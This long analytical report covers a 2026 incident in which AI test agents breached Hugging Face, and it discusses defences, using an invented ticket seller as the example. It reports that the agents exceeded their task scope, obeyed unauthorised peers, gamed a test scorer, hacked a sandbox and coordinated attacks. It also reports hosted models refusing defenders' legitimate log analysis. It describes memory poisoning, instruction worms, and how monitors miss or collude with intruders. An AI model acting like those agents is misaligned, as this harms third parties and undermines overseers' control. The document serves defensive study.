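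After the incident, OpenAI set out to monitor identity and control-plane activity consistently across its research systems and to add deception-based tripwires. A common kind is a fake credential that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. These take little effort to deploy and normally produce few false alarms. A legitimate agent that tries every credential it finds would also trigger them, but the owner would probably want to know about that behavior too.

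### Agent memory and instruction files

Agents give an intruder another place to persist. A language model does not by itself retain information between sessions, so the software around it saves text and supplies it again later. This text includes memory, which is the notes an agent writes about its work, and instruction files, which the agent's owner writes. Tool registries list the add-ons an agent may use and often describe when to use them.

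Software projects mostly keep their instructions for coding agents in files named AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 public repositories. These files contain the rules that a new human contributor would learn from colleagues, such as which tests to run before submitting a change. An agent treats them as authoritative, so an intruder who can edit them may not need an account.

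*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) uses the term "soft persistence" for a foothold that an attacker keeps through text the agent will read again in later sessions. It is weaker than an administrator account because the agent may ignore the text, but when the agent does act on the text, it uses its own legitimate credentials. If the ticket seller's managing AI has a false note that an account belongs to the backup supplier, it may defend that account to the engineers for months.

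An attack through an agent's memory is hard to trace when it takes effect long after it was planted. *PerMIT* (2026) describes an attack in which text from a single untrusted tool lay dormant in an agent's memory until a later session. A monitor that checks one exchange at a time may log a harmless-looking note in March and an odd action in April without connecting them.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested the effect of false memories on ten agents without defences. With clean memories, the agents completed between 91 and 97 percent of tasks correctly. Poisoned memories moved between 55 and 67 percent of responses towards the attacker's chosen result. Text from tools or other agents did more damage than text from users. Agents that broke their notes into separate facts resisted poisoning better than those that stored whole passages.

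Such rates may not reflect the risk to a real company. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier memory attacks for assuming that the attacker could already write to the memory or had the user's credentials. Another attack had to make the agent store the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent. But the same paper points out that few researchers have worked on defences for memory that an attacker reaches through the agent's tools.

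### Instructions that spread between agents

Written instructions can spread between agents much as a computer worm spreads between machines, if an agent stores them and passes them on. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a personal-agent framework with more than 40,000 active installations. By default, OpenClaw loads its instruction files at the start of every session without checking them for tampering.

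The experiment consisted of 2,250 trials on an isolated network, using five models, three delivery routes and three kinds of unwanted action. A trial succeeded only if an agent stored the instruction, carried it out after a restart and passed it on in a later conversation. This happened in 63 percent of trials overall, from 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with MiniMax-M2.5. The most successful route was a third-party add-on, at 82 percent. In a further 90 trials, the stored instruction was still there after five restarts every time.

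Some chains reached five agents, but instructions tended to weaken when each agent had to write them out again. Real message channels are also busier than the test network, and a person might notice one agent asking another to change its settings. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect slower spread outside the laboratory. The persistence result is probably more robust than the rate of spread, because the files stayed in place without further persuasion.

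Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found similar spread in three other tests, each on a different open-source framework that they did not name because its developers were still fixing the flaws. Instructions passed along chains of three agents and also crossed from one framework to another. The researchers describe the danger as three events in order:

tainted write → exposed read → high-risk action

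In this kind of attack, text that an outsider has influenced enters a file, and the model later reads it and takes an action such as running commands or changing permissions. Ordinary access controls have trouble stopping this because the agent may be allowed to do each step. On one framework, disabling messages stopped the instruction from spreading but left it in place, while disabling file writing stopped it from persisting but not from spreading. Only the most restrictive setting stopped both, and it also kept the agent from doing its normal work.

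### Protecting what agents remember

Warnings in an agent's own instruction file give only limited protection. In tests on four of their models, Zhang and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 percent with the strongest wording they found in public use. Limiting which commands the agents could run stopped the unwanted actions, but the agents still stored the attack's instructions and passed them on at nearly the same rate. A company that checked only for harmful commands would have missed this continued spread.

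Sandboxing reduced storage, action and spread to zero because the sandbox discarded changes to the instruction file at the end of each session. It also discards useful changes, however, and none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the researchers could read had sandboxing enabled. Human approval takes time. One operator reported that it took 20 to 30 minutes a day, and then relaxed the requirement.

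Zha and Wang propose a more selective defence. It locks instruction files while the agent runs, admits notes to trusted memory only in a fixed format, and withholds high-risk powers from a model that has read untrusted text. It blocked every attack they tried on one framework. They also prove that such attacks cannot persist if the system enforces the rules completely. However, the proof requires treating everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted until something outside the model clears it. The ticket seller's managing AI reads error messages all day, so it would be unable to make repairs most of the time unless the company built a reliable way to clear what the AI writes. The researchers have not yet published how much the defence slows an agent down.

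The ticket seller could compromise by treating instruction files like source code. The files would sit in a store that keeps every version and records who made each change. The managing AI could not write to them, and an engineer would review each edit. Review takes longer when a company uses several agents. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) notes that different coding tools read different files, so a team may have to keep several copies of the same rule consistent.

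Engineers could not also review every note in the managing AI's memory. The system can instead record where each note came from and use that to limit what the agent may do because of it. The agent might use a note based on an error message to decide where to look for a fault, but never to justify creating an account. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that the main problem is untrusted text gaining authority, which detecting hostile text does not solve.

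Limits on memory also make the agent less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that writing notes freely and retrieving them often helps agents with long tasks but also exposes the agents to more attacks. The ticket seller could let unreviewed notes expire after a month, just as its credentials expire after an hour. Its managing AI would then sometimes have to diagnose the same fault twice.

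## AI monitors as defenders: what they have caught and missed

Expiring credentials and reviewed notes limit what an intruder can keep, but someone still has to notice the intruder. At the ticket seller, this is mainly the AI monitor's job. No company could afford to have a language model read everything that 400 machines record, so most of the monitor is ordinary software that selects what the model reads.

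### From raw records to an alarm

Suppose the cluster produces 100 million records a day, and one night an intruder does three things. At 2:10 it uses the timetable service's key to read a settings file that contains a database password. At 2:40 it uses that password to log in to the customer database from a machine that has never connected to it. At 3:15 it copies the customer table into backup storage. The accompanying table traces this invented day's records through the monitor.

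| Step | What happens | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Collectors send records to the log store | 100 million records |
| Cheap rules | Fixed tests keep or drop each record | 20,000 records |
| Grouping | Software links records that seem related | 800 groups |
| Judgement | A language model reads each group | 12 suspicious groups |
| Escalation | The system pages an engineer or blocks something | 12 alarms |

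Collection fails if the system never records the event. Logging every successful database login takes up storage and slows the database, so a company may log only failed logins, in which case the successful 2:40 login doesn't appear in the log. A rootkit can also falsify records before they leave the machine.

Rules take little compute because each one checks something simple, such as whether a machine has made this connection before. That rule would keep the 2:40 login. Most rules would drop the 2:10 event, since the timetable service reads its settings file all the time. The language model never receives the events that the rules drop, so a better model wouldn't help catch them.

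Grouping usually relies on a shared account, machine or time period. Here the intruder changed accounts halfway through, so a system that groups by account splits the intrusion in two, and neither half looks alarming. Grouping may also not reduce the workload much. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face's investigators sorted about 17,600 actions by the July intruder into some 6,280 clusters, an average of fewer than three actions per cluster.

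The language model then receives each group with some context, such as who owns the account and which changes the engineers have approved, and returns a verdict with reasons. The model may too readily clear activity that has an innocent explanation. For example, copying a table into the backup area at 3:15 could pass as a routine backup. Text that the intruder planted in the records may also cause a wrong verdict.

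A correct alert doesn't help if the engineer who receives it is asleep or dismisses it. Automatic blocking avoids waiting for an engineer but can interrupt legitimate work. The ticket seller could let its monitor suspend the timetable service's key without human approval, because customers can manage with a slightly old timetable for ten minutes. Suspending the payment service's key would stop all sales, so the company might want a person to make that decision unless the evidence is very strong.

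### What different records can show

Network and identity records show which machines communicated and which accounts made which requests, whether the intruder is a human or an AI. At OpenAI, scanning on the internal network triggered the June 27 alert, and unusual identity-related requests triggered the July 19 alert. But these records reveal little about purpose, which is probably one reason the June responders let the run continue.

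Identity records may deserve the most attention on an AI-managed cluster. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze of the victim's July 27 report, concludes that the agents' most damaging gains inside Hugging Face came more from badly managed identities than from software flaws. One stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters because of an old configuration mistake. A program that processes datasets has no reason to administer other clusters, so even a simple rule could flag such a request. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine identities that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human".

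Records of an agent's actions are more specific, listing the commands it ran and the tools it called. A monitor can also check an action before it takes effect. But many harmful actions look harmless on their own. An engineer who saw only the 3:15 copy would need to know about the two earlier events to understand it.

An agent can state its purpose outright in its written reasoning. During the July attack, one agent wrote a line that OpenAI later published: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". A network record from that moment might have shown only a connection to a popular website.

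But normally only the party running a model can read its reasoning. Hugging Face could not read the agents' reasoning while they were in its systems. The ticket seller could read its own managing AI's reasoning, if the supplier provides it, and might learn that someone had hijacked the agent or that it had exceeded its task. The company has only the other records for an agent that a criminal runs elsewhere. Reasoning can also be incomplete or misleading, so a monitor should compare it with what the agent did.

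### What Hugging Face's AI detected

Hugging Face was running a monitor of roughly this design in July. Language models separated real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry, and Hugging Face reported on July 16 that correlating those signals had exposed the compromise.

Its longer report of July 27 gives a less favourable account of the monitor. According to noze's summary, several layers of the company's security software, including the central log system, produced signals during the attack. Nothing raised their severity as it should have, or combined them into one picture while the attack was under way.

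The intruder stayed from early Saturday until Monday, so both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late. The monitor seems to have collected signals reasonably well but was slow to group and escalate them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

The case is good evidence that AI triage can pick out an intruder in real production telemetry, but weaker evidence that it can do so in time, especially since this intruder was so active. Investigators dated 7,677 of the recovered actions to that Saturday.

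Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers can already turn on. The list is useful for checking a monitor's coverage, but the rules might not have led anyone to act sooner, since Hugging Face had signals too.

AI was more clearly useful to Hugging Face once the investigation began. The company ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

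The analysis agents had an unusually good source. According to the account Schneier quotes, responders stopping the intrusion retrieved logs that the attacking agents had left on the outside machine they used as a base. Those logs recorded the attackers' activity, so the analysis agents did not have to find hostile events among millions of harmless ones. They could match the entries with Hugging Face's own records. Most victims would have only their own records and would probably work more slowly.

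Some of the evidence was also unreadable at first because the attacking agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze's summary, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25 percent of the secrets, and investigators recovered four times as many after decoding. A triage model that reads records as they arrive has the same problem, so evidence may go unrecognized in the logs for days.

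Hugging Face has not published an error rate for its analysis agents, and the agents that examined transcripts of the same incident for outside investigators made mistakes. But other evidence supports some of the company's main conclusions. Network records ruled out bulk copying from an internal database, and the fingerprints of its published software matched the expected ones.

### When hosted models refused to help

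Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models hosted by their providers. The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run privately. Running it on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face does not regard the episode as an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident.

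SANS Internet Storm Center adds that the test should use real malicious material. Harmless samples would pass through the filters and reveal nothing.

A refusal could harm the ticket seller well before any investigation. Its monitor uses a supplier's model, and the groups of records most likely to trigger the supplier's filter are those that contain real attacks. If the surrounding software treats a refusal as an empty answer and moves on, the monitor will miss those attacks. The software should instead raise an alarm or send the records to a second model.

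Other defenders have had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported high refusal rates across the leading models. In *The safety penalty* (2026), a post for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco argues that the restrictions hamper real-time incident response. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) described complaints from professionals the providers had already vetted. The same request might get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal after that. This inconsistency makes advance testing less reassuring, because a model that answers a request during testing may refuse it later.

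Providers have since loosened the rules for vetted defenders. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters from OpenAI's general models for approved defenders, and the company lists incident response among its uses. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work.

OpenAI also measured how often its models complete requests for advanced offensive work, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with the filters on and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 percent. Blue access made almost no difference because the model itself has learned to refuse these requests. The figures do not cover much milder requests, such as explaining what an intruder's commands did. Blue access would probably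 help an investigator whose material a filter had blocked, as happened to Hugging Face.

Anthropic made the models that refused Hugging Face. In October, its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that qualifying security professionals could apply for three levels of access with less blocking. Anthropic's generally available models still block most cyber work. Two days after that announcement, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that gives defenders of critical infrastructure its leading models and help from on-site engineers.

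These programmes are worthwhile, but a company has to join before it has an intruder to deal with. OpenAI requires identity checks, monitoring and legal statements, and since September individual members have also needed hardware security keys. Hosted access still means sending the attacker's data, and any credentials in it, to another company.

A local model therefore remains a sensible fallback as long as using one is legal. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

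### OpenAI's tests after the fact

After the incident, OpenAI assessed whether three of its existing safeguards would have caught the agents. None of them had been running on the tests.

OpenAI says the filters that screen customers' cybersecurity requests would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is the least informative result, because ExploitGym asks for working exploits, so the filters would flag even an agent that was only doing what OpenAI had told it to do. Responders would have faced the same ambiguity as on June 27 many times.

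The reasoning monitor is more promising. It examines tool use and sequences of actions as well as a model's reasoning. OpenAI claims the current version would have given more than a day's warning before the first server secrets leaked at 4:38 UTC on July 11. That would put the alert before 4:38 on July 10, about five hours before an agent found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials.

A day's warning would have been more than enough time to stop this attack. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and its new 30-minute rule for pausing would then apply. If both steps had been in place and worked, the agents would have been stopped long before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

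The last safeguard, auto-review, uses a second model to assess any action that needs elevated permissions before it takes effect. If the action is risky, the system blocks it or prompts the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each agent run that OpenAI tested. This is a strong result for detection, since one flag per run is enough to alert someone, but it is less reassuring for prevention because an agent may need only one of the actions that auto-review missed.

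A replay also cannot show how an agent would have responded to a block. The recorded agents continued because their actions had succeeded. If auto-review had stopped one of them, that agent might have given up or tried something that is not in the records.

How impressive the monitors' results are depends on what their developers already knew. When OpenAI wrote that it had improved the monitors with hindsight, it was describing its later review of past training and test runs, but the deployed version probably shares at least some of the improvements. Testing a monitor on a case that helped to shape it gives weaker evidence that it would catch a new one. A more convincing test would tune the monitor on the May message board alone and then run it on the July records.

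OpenAI has not published how many runs it tested with auto-review, or how often either safeguard would have flagged agents that were behaving properly. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can tell whether the early page would have stood out or been lost among many others.

The number of agents involved also made detection easier. Over 50 had joined the July message board within a few hours. Suppose a poor monitor recognises each participating agent only one time in ten, and that its mistakes are independent. Its chance of missing all 50 is

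0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. The same monitor would miss a single intruding agent 90 percent of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, particularly when the agents are copies of one model, so the true chance of missing all 50 would be higher. Even so, OpenAI's claim about the early page is believable without assuming that its monitor is very good. It cannot tell a defender much about finding one quiet agent.

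### Finding flaws and backdoors in software

An AI monitor can also inspect software before the managing AI deploys it. Recent models are very good at finding vulnerabilities, the accidental flaws that attackers exploit. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, and that Google fixed the problem after OpenAI's researchers validated it. The model also found at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and more than 400 in the kernel of another operating system.

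These counts do not give a detection rate. OpenAI's announcement omits how many suspected flaws were false and how many real ones the model missed. One of the company's internal tests is closer to what a defender needs, because each code sample contains a known vulnerability. But the score also depends on the quality of the model's report, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter and less detailed reports, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that it found fewer vulnerabilities.

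Success rates also depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets. SANS Internet Storm Center put the strongest models at roughly 10 to 20 percent on exploitation benchmarks such as ExploitGym. OpenAI reported that its models had solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 78 percent, at least once over many attempts. OpenAI's figure is relevant to a defender who can scan the same program repeatedly. If a monitor examines each event only once, its success rate is likely to be closer to a single-attempt rate. Both figures measure exploitation, which is a different task from telling good software from bad.

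Finding more flaws has not yet made systems much safer overall. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to a powerful Anthropic model. These partners found many vulnerabilities, but Anthropic acknowledged in October that cyber risk had not fallen enough. The company now also offers free scans to open-source projects.

Models that are good at finding vulnerabilities may not be as good at finding backdoors. A model can often prove that a vulnerability is real by building a working exploit, which weeds out false alarms. There is no equally clear test for a backdoor. For example, the code for remote login may be nearly identical whether maintenance staff or an intruder asked for it.

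Whether an AI monitor can catch malicious code also depends on which form of the software it reads. The code that activated the XZ backdoor was only in the release archives, and SolarWinds' source files contained the malicious code only during the build. The ordinary source code did not contain the complete backdoor in either case, so a model would have needed to read the release archive or the compiled program. Compiled programs lack most of the names and comments that make source code readable.

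A useful test of backdoor detection therefore has to include compiled programs, with as many clean ones as backdoored ones. If a model flags 30 of 50 backdoored programs and 15 of 50 clean ones, its detection rate is 60 percent and its false-positive rate is 30 percent. The detection rate alone would be misleading, since a model that flagged all 100 programs would score 100 percent. The ticket seller should run such a test on its own software, because a false-positive rate measured on other programs may not apply.

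### Decoy credentials and other tripwires

Tripwires such as decoy credentials avoid most of these difficulties because they do not require judging whether an event looks hostile. The ticket seller could leave a key with no privileges somewhere an intruder might search, such as an old settings file. Using the key would set off an alarm that identifies the machine that used it and, if each decoy is in a different place, the file the intruder read.

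The method suits agents that try every credential they find, as one did with the exposed Hugging Face credentials in July. A more selective intruder is harder to catch. If a company has n credentials, d of them decoys, and an intruder tries k at random, the chance of an alarm is

P = 1 − C(n−d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five decoys among 100 credentials, the result depends strongly on how many the intruder tries.

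| Credentials tried | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 30 | 84% |
| 100 | 100% |

These figures are only a guide, because real intruders do not choose at random. A decoy that offers access to something valuable is likely to catch intruders more often than estimated here, and an unappealing one will catch them less often.

An intruder who reads a decoy without using it triggers no alarm unless the storage system also reports reads. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud vaults. A decoy in such a vault could raise an alarm as soon as it is read, if no legitimate program reads the whole vault at once. OpenAI has not published results for the tripwires it is adding.

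Innocent people and programs rarely touch a decoy, so contact with one is a good trigger for automatic action. The ticket seller's monitor could isolate the machine that presented the decoy key without waiting for an engineer. The seller should exempt the few machines whose loss would stop sales, and have the monitor page someone about those instead.

A decoy looks like an abandoned account in the company's inventory of machine identities, so the managing AI may propose deleting it. The engineer who reviews these proposals therefore needs a list of the decoys. The managing AI should not have that list, because anyone who hijacked the AI could read it.

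Decoy credentials offer little protection if the intruder steers the managing AI and uses only the AI's legitimate access. In that case, the company can add a decoy customer record with an email address that appears nowhere else. Any message to that address suggests that someone has copied the customer table and is using it. This would detect the 3:15 copy even if every earlier step of the monitor had failed, but only after the data had left.

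## Collusion and competition between agents

A decoy works without anyone's judgement, but most of the ticket seller's defence depends on its AI monitor raising an alarm when another agent misbehaves. The monitor may be the same model as the intruder, and it might fail to raise the alarm for several reasons.

### Four ways a monitor can fail to oppose an intruder

Suppose an intruding agent copies the customer table, and the monitor reads the record of the copying but raises no alarm. If nobody has planted a backdoor in the monitor, four explanations are likely.

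| Failure | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | The two exchanged messages, and the monitor agreed to stay silent | Closing or recording the channels between agents |
| Tacit cooperation | Without any message, the monitor recognised another agent and chose to protect it | Monitors that gain nothing from an intruder's success |
| Persuasion | The intruder described the copy as a routine backup, and the monitor believed it | Verdicts based on facts the intruder cannot write |
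| Shared blind spot | Both models learned from similar data, so the copy looked as ordinary to the monitor as to the intruder | A check that works in a different way |

Only explicit agreement and tacit cooperation are collusion. A monitor that an intruder has persuaded, or that has a blind spot, is still trying to do its job. Isolating a monitor from other agents or retraining it to be more loyal would not fix a blind spot.

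Engineers could narrow down why the monitor stayed silent by replaying the records. If it raises an alarm once they remove the intruder's description, the text probably persuaded it. If it still stays silent, they can stage a similar copy. A monitor that also misses the staged copy probably has a blind spot. If it repeatedly catches the staged copy but clears the intruder's, and no messages between the two turn up, tacit cooperation becomes more likely. That would still be hard to prove, since the monitor may have recognised the staged copy as a test.

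### What a second monitor adds

An obvious precaution is to buy a second monitor. Suppose each monitor misses a fraction m of attacks, and their errors have correlation r. The correlation is 0 if one monitor's misses are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks. Then

P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1−m)

The first term is the share that both would miss by coincidence. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often they miss together than coincidence would explain. If each monitor misses 10 percent of attacks, the formula gives these results:

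| Correlation r | Attacks both miss | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the company would do slightly better to replace its monitor with one that misses 5 percent of attacks than to add a second AI model as a monitor. Adding a crude check that misses half of all attacks would work just as well as the replacement, provided that the check's errors are unrelated to the monitor's, because together they would miss 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. A simple rule or a decoy credential can therefore help as much as a second AI model.

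The second monitor also raises false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the 800 groups of records it reads in a night, each raises eight false alarms. Together they raise about 12 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, or about 16 if the correlation is zero. The company could cut these by acting only when both monitors flag the same group, but at a correlation of 0.5 it would then miss 14.5 percent of attacks, more than it would with one monitor.

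The formula describes an average over some set of attacks. An intruder that knows which models the company uses may favour actions that both models are likely to miss, so a correlation measured on ordinary attacks is probably too low for such an intruder's attacks.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this kind of correlation among nine AI models that labelled 1,000 pieces of text. The correlation averaged 0.39 across pairs of models and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. If two monitors each missed 10 percent of attacks with a correlation of 0.39, 4.5 percent of attacks would get past both.

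The same paper converts the correlation into a number of effective votes, meaning how many fully independent judges would supply as much evidence as the panel:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n−1)·r)

By this formula, nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.2. Even a unanimous vote carried only that much evidence. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors, although on one dataset judges from the same family shared noticeably more of them.

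An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered many more models, but it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent. These rates cannot be used as r because they depend on each question having several wrong answers. A monitor can miss an attack only by raising no alarm, so two monitors that both miss it always agree.

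Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only about two percentage points once the analysis controlled for accuracy. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The fact that a company's two monitors come from different suppliers is therefore weak evidence that they are independent.

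Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected given the models' accuracy, and they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

The researchers also had nine AI judges mark other models' free-text answers. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge still gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41. If monitors have the same bias, they may treat an intruder built on a similar model more leniently, even without collusion.

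Most of these results come from exam questions and labelling tasks, and the models in the two 2025 papers are now old. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that, in code inspection, mixing models of different origins did not measurably improve detection, and that the skill of the individual monitors mattered more. The ticket seller would be unwise to assume a correlation near zero. Until it has its own figures, 0.2 to 0.6 seems a reasonable guess.

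The company can measure the correlation by staging attacks. Suppose it stages 200, each monitor misses 20, and 11 of those misses are the same attacks. Then m is 0.1, both monitors miss 5.5 percent, and

r = (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5

A result based on 11 shared misses is rough, but it comes from the company's own systems.

### Whether capable agents would collude

Blind spots can be measured today, but the danger of collusion is more disputed. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion tends to get harder as systems differ more in capabilities, knowledge, situations and roles, especially when some roles are adversarial, such as auditor or competitor. He concludes that developers can readily avoid collusion even among superintelligent systems. His claim concerns systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own in the world.

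The standard objection is that very capable agents would see that they all do better by cooperating than by informing on each other. They might not even need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others reason and cooperate if it judged them likely enough to do the same. On this view, a designer who sets agents up to inform on each other is betting that none of them will find a way around the arrangement.

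Much of the disagreement over whether agents would collude is about incentives. Agents with unrelated goals have no obvious reason to side with each other against humans, and any alliance might last only until one could overpower the other. However, two such agents may both want to be free of human oversight, and each may prefer half of the gains to none. Making them true opponents would require giving one the exact reverse of the other's goals, and nobody knows how to set a language model's goals that precisely.

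The other crux is what the monitor knows. To cooperate tacitly with an intruder in the hope of a return, a monitor would have to recognise it as a possible partner, predict that it would reciprocate, and be in a position to benefit later. The ticket seller can make each of these difficult by using a monitor that receives only a fixed form, keeps no memory from one night to the next and can do little except raise an alarm. Drexler's argument concerns question-answering systems much like this monitor, so it is much less reassuring about the managing AI, which has a memory and wide powers.

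These precautions would be less effective if the monitor and the intruder were copies of one model, since each could predict the other by considering what it would do itself. They would not help at all if the monitor favoured other AI systems without expecting anything in return.

Adding monitors makes collusion riskier for an intruder only if they decide independently. Suppose each monitor has just a 10 percent chance of reporting an intruder that proposes a deal. With 20 independent monitors, the chance that none reports it is

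0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

If the 20 are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is still 90 percent. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for a large and varied group. It is much weaker for two very capable agents that deal mainly with each other, and the ticket seller has only two agents of its own. The studies of shared mistakes don't show whether agents would make the same choice, because models that miss the same attacks might still differ in their willingness to report a partner.

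### Cooperation and refusal in July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face provide the best public record of how capable agents treat each other when nobody is directing them. They cooperated far more than their separate tasks required. According to OpenAI, some looked for flaws, others searched for credentials, and others focused on communication. One agent became a coordinator and, by METR's estimate, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

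Some agents also risked their own tasks for the group by volunteering for experiments on the test's scorer that were likely to make them fail. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little time left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer announced a test and was not heard from again, and others then warned everyone not to repeat it. Another had promised to take part but tried to put it off for two hours, until a peer pressed it to keep its word. It had reasoned earlier, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

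Many of the agents that volunteered for these sacrifices believed they could no longer succeed at their own tasks, so they gave up little by helping. Still, METR noticed no agents that tried to free-ride on the others' work, and it found only a few explicit trades.

Agents also followed instructions from peers that had no authority over them. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents "are not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with" and is training newer models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

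Other agents refused, including one that judged the attack "clearly unethical". When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. The agent that vetoed the email was itself using a sandbox that the group had hacked. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But refusal was uncommon, and METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

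Agents also interfered with each other. One group's programs kept blocking another's queue on Hugging Face's machines despite requests to pause. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, took their silence as consent and went ahead. On July 13, an agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, though at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

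### Why the July agents were not monitors

These agents were all peers, and nearly all of them ran on the same model, took the same test and wanted to fool its scorer. Nobody had asked any of them to watch the others, and none stood to gain by reporting what it saw. By Drexler's argument, collusion should be easy in these conditions, so the incident is not evidence against that argument.

It also isn't good evidence of tacit cooperation, because the agents communicated constantly. However, agents often understood messages that seemed far too terse for an outsider to follow, which supports the worry about copies. METR suggests that this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

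OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication resulted from training its models to work with other agents. The ticket seller's monitor may well be built on a model with similar training, since suppliers sell the same models for teamwork and monitoring. Even a company with no reason to suspect collusion should therefore test whether its monitor follows instructions from other agents.

Some agents that considered alerting humans concluded that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. One saw a private key in a log and called for urgent containment, but posted the call to the message board. A monitor has both the task of reporting and a channel to an engineer, so neither reason applies to it. That is encouraging, though METR found so few agents that considered reporting that their reasons may not be typical.

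METR's analysis agents were closer to monitors, since investigators had asked them to look for misconduct. METR warned that reading about so much cooperation between agents could have made collusion more salient to the analysis agents, but their known failures look more like persuasion or a shared blind spot than collusion.

### Competition as a defence

A company can try to reward its monitors for catching intruders and each other's mistakes. Deployed models aren't paid, so these rewards have to work through training or selection. The model's supplier can train a monitor on activity it knows to be an attack. The company can regularly stage attacks, keep the monitors that catch them and replace those that don't.

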